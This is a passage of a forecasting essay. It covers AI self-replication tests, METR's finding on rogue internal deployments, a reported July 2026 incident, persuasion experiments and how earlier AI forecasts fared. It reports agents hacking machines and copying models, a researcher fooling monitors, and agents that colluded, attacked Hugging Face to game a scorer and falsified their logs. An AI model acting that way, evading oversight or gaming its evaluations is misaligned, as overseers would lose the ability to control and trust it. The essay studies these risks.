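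AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best public trend. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The five best models that summer did well at the early stages of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to deploy a copy and keep access to the machine. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete the stages in sequence without being noticed.

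AISI warns against treating its report as a forecast, so extending the trend here is only an illustration. The score rose from 5% to 60% in about two and a half years, which means the odds of success grew nearly fourfold a year. At that rate, the score would reach about 90% around the end of 2026 and 97% in autumn 2027. If replication took ten steps, each with a chance of success equal to the average score, the chance of completing all ten would have been well under 1% in summer 2025 and would rise to about 35% at the end of 2026 and 74% in autumn 2027.

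That calculation probably gives too early a date, because it uses an average score and models are weaker at the later stages. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) scored persistence separately from copying and also found significant obstacles to lasting replication, including the models' trouble keeping track of context. It appeared in September 2025, so the models it tested are now more than a year old. In a newer test, from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an automated process periodically shuts down some of an agent's services to reclaim resources. This is more realistic, but a routine clean-up is much easier to survive than a person looking for the agent.

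### Complete runs in 2026

In May 2026 the research group Palisade published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which tested the whole self-replication sequence instead of its parts. Models were asked to break into a test machine on an isolated network and set up a working copy of an AI system there. The targets were deliberately easy, with one weakness each and no defences. The table shows the results for two companies' models, excluding runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs.

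| Model | Released | Runs ending in a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The jump in success from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be sampling noise. It also resembles the sudden rise expected when a task requires a chain of successful steps. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones in each run, which were not equally hard. The models were already good at breaking in and differed mainly in how well they completed the copying. If the milestones had been equally hard and independent, the success rate at each would have been about 70% for Opus 4, 80% for Opus 4.5 and 97% for Opus 4.6. Multiplying these rates exaggerates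 the improvement but doesn't explain all of it, since the failure rate at each milestone would still have fallen about sevenfold in three months.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, instead of replicating themselves. The open-weight models did copy themselves, but at lower rates: 19% for Qwen3.5-122B and 33% for Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller and newer model. The larger model's success rate fell most after it took control of the target, which it did in 64% of runs. In only 26% did the second agent it launched to do the copying find the files it needed. Better supporting software might fix such a fault without any improvement in the model, which is one reason a low overall score can rise abruptly.

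Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, 19% of attempts succeeded at the first machine, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though each machine had a different weakness. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B made three successive copies on machines in different countries without human help before the researchers stopped it.

A population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts to produce one successor. It might get that many against unguarded machines, but probably far fewer on a defended network. The tests had no defenders, so they provide little evidence about whether a real system would average more than one successor per copy.

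Anthropic published the other main result in October. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether small models could spread across cheap household devices, such as television boxes. Models spread this way would be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that a model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got itself or another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. It also reports that, in a closed network of eight cloud machines imitating such devices, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the full copying cycle, and that it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

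Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication and no hacking, and that Anthropic had set them up to succeed. His description of the tests is largely right. The imitation devices had no protection, so the result is an upper bound, as Zhou and Freeman acknowledge. The model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 could do the work but did not fit on the devices, while models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

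Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, with small self-carrying replicators possible soon afterward. They did not claim to have seen a replicator, and they call the date a rough estimate. The forecast has the weaknesses of any extrapolation from a short trend. It also covers only the copying cycle on unprotected devices, so even if small models match GLM-5.2 on schedule, that would not show that they can get past a password.

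Such a system would also be slow. In one experiment, a 26-billion-parameter model spread over 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. A population that doubled every three days would grow a thousandfold in a month if nobody interfered, but this slowness also gives defenders time to respond while there are few copies.

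### Starting from inside an AI company

An agent that an AI company already runs on its own computers can skip the hardest early steps. It needs no money and may not need to move its weights. METR examined the remaining steps in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report concerns a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

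According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

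The split matches the pattern in AISI's results, where persistence was among the agents' weakest areas. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

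METR also did limited testing of the companies' defences. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors can read a model's written reasoning, but these did not read the researcher's notes, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. The finding that agents could not hide therefore depends partly on models continuing to reason in words that a monitor can follow.

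### The July 2026 incident

Two months after METR's report, agents in an OpenAI cyber security evaluation carried out a large unauthorised operation. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI did not know about the attack as it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

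The incident is most relevant to acting without permission and going unnoticed. Agents reached an outside company's systems, divided up the work, and left information that later agents used, so a project could continue after any individual agent stopped. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Investigators found some falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In May, METR had considered stealth a weakness, and these agents were not even trying very hard to deceive human investigators.

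It is much less relevant to replication. OpenAI supplied the computers the agents ran on and started the model copies they ran from. None of the investigation's main findings involves an agent copying its weights or paying for its own computing power. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, which suggests that the group depended on OpenAI to keep it running. The investigators did not know why so many runs stopped at once. Their work also did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so they can't rule out that agents achieved more persistence afterward.

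Two other organisations found smaller incidents that summer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber security test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. None had tried to copy itself, according to the company's account in Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one test. AISI contained that incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents were running on its own systems, and removing copies from other people's machines would take much longer.

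A model that could replicate itself would not necessarily try to. In December 2025, AISI saw no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half the models tested attempted it when they controlled a computing cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. The two findings are compatible, since making copies is an obvious way to keep a service available. They suggest that an agent might first replicate to complete an ordinary task, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score.

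Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, published a forecast in late August in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that frontier agents will likely be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. This would reverse METR's finding from the spring. The forecast concerns the shorter chain, in which the company unknowingly keeps providing the computers.

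### Amodei's window, read loosely and strictly

Amodei's range of 2025 to 2028 has about 25 months left. On a loose reading, models are "pretty close" to replicating and surviving in the wild if they can do most of the steps under easy conditions. Models reached that point in the first half of his range. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed the break-in and the copying in four runs out of five, and open-weight models have since copied themselves through several machines in a row.

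No published result exactly matches even the lenient version of the test described earlier, which requires a copy to still be running after 24 hours. Opus 4.6 comfortably exceeded the required success rate, but it was installing another company's model, and the Palisade tests ended once the copy responded. These gaps look small. The lenient version also allows the model a funded account and its own weights, so it would not need to break into another computer.

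The strict wording requires a system to obtain its own weights and money and then survive for 90 days while a security team tries to remove it. No published test comes close to these conditions. The best evidence on survival is METR's finding that internal agents in early 2026 could not have withstood a determined shutdown, and nothing since then has shown a system that could.

The earlier illustration put the strict version seven doublings of task length after the lenient one, which is 25 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Counting from Palisade's results in May 2026 gives June 2028, inside the window, while counting from December 2026 gives January 2029, just outside it. The figure of seven doublings was invented, so the calculation shows only that the strict version could still fall on either side of the deadline. Stronger internal models would make an earlier date more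 likely, and defenders' use of AI would make a later one more likely.

Amodei therefore deserves some credit for the loose version, which is also closer to what he said, but not much, because he gave a four-year range with no probability. The strict version looks about as likely as not to come true within that range.

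## Forecasting persuasion

A shift in opinion can't keep doubling the way a time horizon can, because researchers usually measure persuasion on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). If a model moved people by 10 points today and its effect doubled every year, it would have to move them by 160 points after four years, which is more than the whole scale. Someone who already rates a policy at 70 can rise by at most 30 points.

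The effect also depends on the audience and the topic. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports a 2024 experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a model promoting a presidential candidate. Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump model moved almost four points towards him. Similar conversations about less familiar policy questions often move people by about ten points.

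The standard test of persuasion is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or to a control group that has a neutral one, then compare the two groups' opinions. AI companies have sometimes used weaker evidence. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that OpenAI rated the political persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly on how persuasive its messages seemed to raters. How persuasive a message seems is a poor guide to how much it changes minds.

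Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and AISI, has led several of the largest experiments. The first, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), tested single messages rather than conversations. In spring 2024, 25,982 Americans read short messages written by people or by one of 24 models. A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points, and each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9. But Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models, did not significantly outperform a model with 7 billion parameters. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which the best models already did perfectly. The researchers therefore expected a ceiling of about 12 points, though they noted that models trained to persuade might exceed it.

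### What makes a conversation persuasive

The main study of persuasion in conversation is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more than the message.

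The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions separately, so they could estimate how much each one added.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, only models the researchers had fine-tuned identically | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open-weight models | 2.32 |
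| The same method, companies' own models | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about equal in scale but differed in post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. For the "several replies" method, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change the listener's mind most. Choosing replies this way made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

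Personalisation mattered least in the 2025 study, although Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, had expected that personalised persuasion at scale could be a "dramatic force multiplier". The models received people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, but no method of personalisation added more than one point. Personalisation might work better for a company with years of someone's private conversations.

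The number of checkable factual claims a model made best explained the differences. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the changes that produced more claims often made them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Inventing facts did not itself seem to increase persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

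Later work makes it harder to forecast persuasion from the number of claims. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instructions to use facts. The instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people supporting a position from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. General ability also predicted persuasion poorly. Grok 4 had scored roughly twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad test of expert knowledge, but it was the least persuasive of the four models in the second experiment.

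### Logarithmic returns

Under the 2025 estimate, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed 1.59 points:

effect = present effect + 1.59 × log₁₀(growth in compute)

If compute grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, so exponential growth in compute gives only straight-line growth in persuasion. The forecasts in the table start from the study's figure of 10.6 points for a leading model in 2025. One assumes that compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales. The other assumes 15-fold growth a year, which generously counts better algorithms as extra compute.

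| Years from start | Effect if compute grows 2.5-fold a year (points) | Effect if it grows 15-fold a year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 13.8 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 29.3 |

Doubling the effect to 21.2 points would take 6.7 tenfold increases in compute, or about 4.6 million times as much. That is nearly 17 years away at the slower rate and just under six at the faster one.

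A change in post-training can make this forecast wrong within months. The two versions of GPT-4o came out less than eight months apart. In that time, 2.5-fold annual growth in compute would have added about 0.4 points, but the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. Getting the same gain from scale alone would take about 160 times as much compute, or five and a half years of growth at that rate. Training can also leave a model less persuasive than expected for its compute. Grok 3 probably used about twelve times the compute of GPT-4o, but it was 2.7 points less persuasive than the March version.

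Among the companies' own models, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in scale was only 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The logarithmic rule therefore describes the models that the researchers trained in the same way better than the ones most people use. To forecast how persuasive widely used models will become, a forecaster would have to predict whether a developer will find and use training that happens to make a model more persuasive.

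Information may have diminishing returns too. In a 2026 experiment, a model that made about 37 claims per conversation was 4.2 points more persuasive than the same kind of model limited to about 12. At the other study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, the gap would have been 7.5 points. The two studies covered different issues, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that people can absorb a limited amount of information in 15 minutes.

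### Altman's prediction

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman didn't say when this would happen or which humans AI would have to out-persuade.

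The early evidence went against the forecast. In the 2024 study, no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than messages people wrote. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, conversations with Claude models were about as effective as campaign videos. By August 2025 that had changed. In the first of the two experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, four newer models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement.

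Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the best test, described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran text conversations in which the persuader was either an AI model or a person. The human persuaders included elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

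| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, against AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

During their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The researchers estimated the individual persuasive effects of 275 people, and none of the estimates was above the AI's average.

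So for text conversations between strangers, Altman was right that AI would be more persuasive than expert humans. The last row shows that its advantage came from speed and length. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. At equal speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its lead might be much smaller in spoken conversation, where it can't deliver 300 words almost instantly. A friend or a doctor might also be more persuasive than the strangers in the experiment.

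The order he predicted also holds so far, since AI does not yet outperform top experts at nearly everything. It is harder to judge whether superhuman persuasion came "well before" general superhuman ability. If AI first beat expert persuaders in late 2025 and became superhuman in general at the end of 2027, the gap would be about two years. AI might also have passed the experts before anyone ran this test.

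A stronger reading of "superhuman persuasion", in which an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything, has little support. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with the human groups, but about half did not change sides, and the debaters had picked the issues as winnable. Altman's emphasis may have shifted since. Accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than intentional takeover, according to the summary of his October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

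### Lasting effects and real actions

Most of the measured change in opinion fades. In the 2025 study in Science, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the contest with human experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote or talk to them repeatedly, and these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

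Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI model, averaging seven minutes, raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. In the second experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures.

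The gains in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause, whereas the changes in opinion came mostly from people who didn't. A forecast of opinion change is therefore little help in predicting when AI could mobilise supporters. For some purposes, mobilisation may be the more serious danger, because a campaign can win by getting its own supporters to turn out.

AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the last of the experiments against human experts, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Signing a petition takes little effort and the bonus was small, so these results may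 not carry over to voting or large donations.

### Effect per conversation and number of conversations

All these experiments paid people to take part. Outside them, someone first has to get people to listen:

people persuaded = people reached × average effect on each

Reach probably varies much more than the average effect. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. Similarly, under the compute forecast above, five years of 2.5-fold annual growth in compute would raise the effect of a conversation by about 30%, while doubling the number of political conversations would raise the total effect by 100%.

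Getting people's attention also accounts for much of the cost of persuading them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 by ordinary campaigning, but they judged that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. Their chatbot raised support for one immigration policy by about 13 points, and newer models later raised support for the same policy by an average of 20.3 points. If getting someone into a conversation still costs the same, that improvement would lower the cost per persuaded voter to roughly $31 to $47. Models that cost less to run would save little more, because a campaign would still have to pay for attention.

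A company that runs a popular assistant already has that attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what such a company could do with it. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

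The quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions are spread), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the first would shift about 1% of voters and the second about 21%.

Low exposure only partly explains this. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everyone. By the end, 40% had still never seen a mention. But even among people the assistant argued with, its passing remarks had an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the sustained argument in the open conversation. People also noticed, rating the assistant as slightly more biased and becoming less willing to keep using it.

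This is the most realistic test so far, but the assistant had gentle instructions and no special training in persuasion, so the test does not cover everything a determined company might try. On the other hand, the researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose a company with 100 million users quietly argues for one side of a vote. If this shifts support by one percentage point, the company gains a million supporters, although the experiment's 95% interval runs from a small loss to a gain of 3.7 million. Open conversations that shift support by 21 points would gain as many supporters with about 4.8 million participants. Open persuasion therefore gains more supporters if at least 5% of users take part, but outsiders can detect it much more easily.

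These measures give different dates. If the danger is an AI that argues better in text than expert humans, it existed by the time of the experiments that began in October 2025. If the danger is cheaper persuasion per voter, it may have existed by May 2025, though only on a small scale. The autumn 2026 field experiment found little sign of covert influence over a whole electorate, and there is no established trend to extrapolate for it.

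For that last danger, a forecaster would do better to track how people use chatbots than how persuasive the models are. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. A growth rate can't be estimated from one week of data, and these shares could rise quickly in a single election season even if the models don't improve.

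## How earlier forecasts turned out

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (March 2025), Amodei said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. Early in 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the prediction as a miss. That verdict fits his original words better than his later account does, because he was talking about programming in general and named no company.

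A forecasting record depends as much on which predictions are counted as on how they are worded. The Ledger collects the most prominent predictions about AI, and only one of the five it has settled came true. State of AI Report, an annual review that makes about ten predictions for the next year in each issue, has graded 69 of its own and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Prominent predictions are a poor sample because people repeat the extreme ones, while a publication that grades its own predictions can choose safe questions. The most useful records include every answer to a set of questions chosen in advance.

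A forecast's date should also be judged separately from its direction. Amodei was right that AI would soon write most code at some companies, but a developer who relied on his date would have planned for the change too early. A forecast given as a range can only be judged alongside many others. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 (*Forecasting AI 2025 update*, 2025). If a reader judges uncertainty well, about 27 of the 30 ranges should contain the answer, so a single miss means little.

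### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems that Steinhardt's group had compiled. At the time, the best system solved 6.9% of them.

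*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, to be 12.7% by 30 June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, about the level they had predicted for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than they predicted on a video test, but somewhat slower on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

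Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which made the misses look worse. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The score reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

The size of the miss was partly due to chance. Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. The previous best score was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Benchmark scores can jump like this whenever someone applies a new method, so a single score on a fixed date is a noisy test of a forecaster.

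Steinhardt had thought even the contest's forecasts were too aggressive, so he registered his own for the next round. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the June 2023 result on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. So people who had taken in the first surprise could forecast the next year well, though this conclusion is based on only two questions.

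### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records on general questions, often geopolitical ones. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened in AI.

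| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress for some reason particular to AI, not because they were pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

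Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. This is evidence for extrapolation, but it is somewhat weak, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. A formula that predicts no surprises will score well on such questions.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted.

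The panel did little better in spring 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

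Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original trend from 2019 to 2025. Most panel members' forecasts therefore implied a return to that earlier pace. Their longer-term forecasts implied even slower growth. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, which is only 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, or one about every 20 months. Neither METR's record nor the experts' own forecast for 2026 suggests such a slowdown.

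### Two opposite errors about biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers a capability closer to the thresholds that developers use. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix failed laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. The study reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

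The same experts had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. By their own answers, the risk was already 1.5%, five times what they had thought.

Forecasters erred in the opposite direction about a 2025 laboratory trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models, including some with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

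| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. The percentages fit only five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The trial is still good evidence against a success rate anywhere near 27%.

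Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test and overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the lab. Moving every date earlier to correct the first error would have made the second one worse. After seeing the results of the lab trial, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find a 7% success rate among beginners using AI.

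### Forecasting OpenAI's own thresholds

The survey question closest to this report's subject came from the AI Digest, an educational website, which asked 421 people whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during 2025. Most of them were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Question for 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
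|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raises cyber security risk from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises autonomy risk from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises persuasion risk from medium to high | 40% | Void: OpenAI dropped the category |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
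| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a cyber security test | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts imply that OpenAI would raise one or two of the three levels that could still be scored, and it raised all three. On biology, many respondents argued that models would not invent new kinds of threat. They seem to have been right, but OpenAI's threshold also covered giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and that criterion decided the outcome. The error came as much from misreading the threshold as from misjudging AI progress.

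The survey's benchmark forecasts were good, especially for FrontierMath. But OpenAI announced o3 as the survey was getting under way, and the model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 72%. Respondents who answered after that already knew about the year's most important new method. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

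### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

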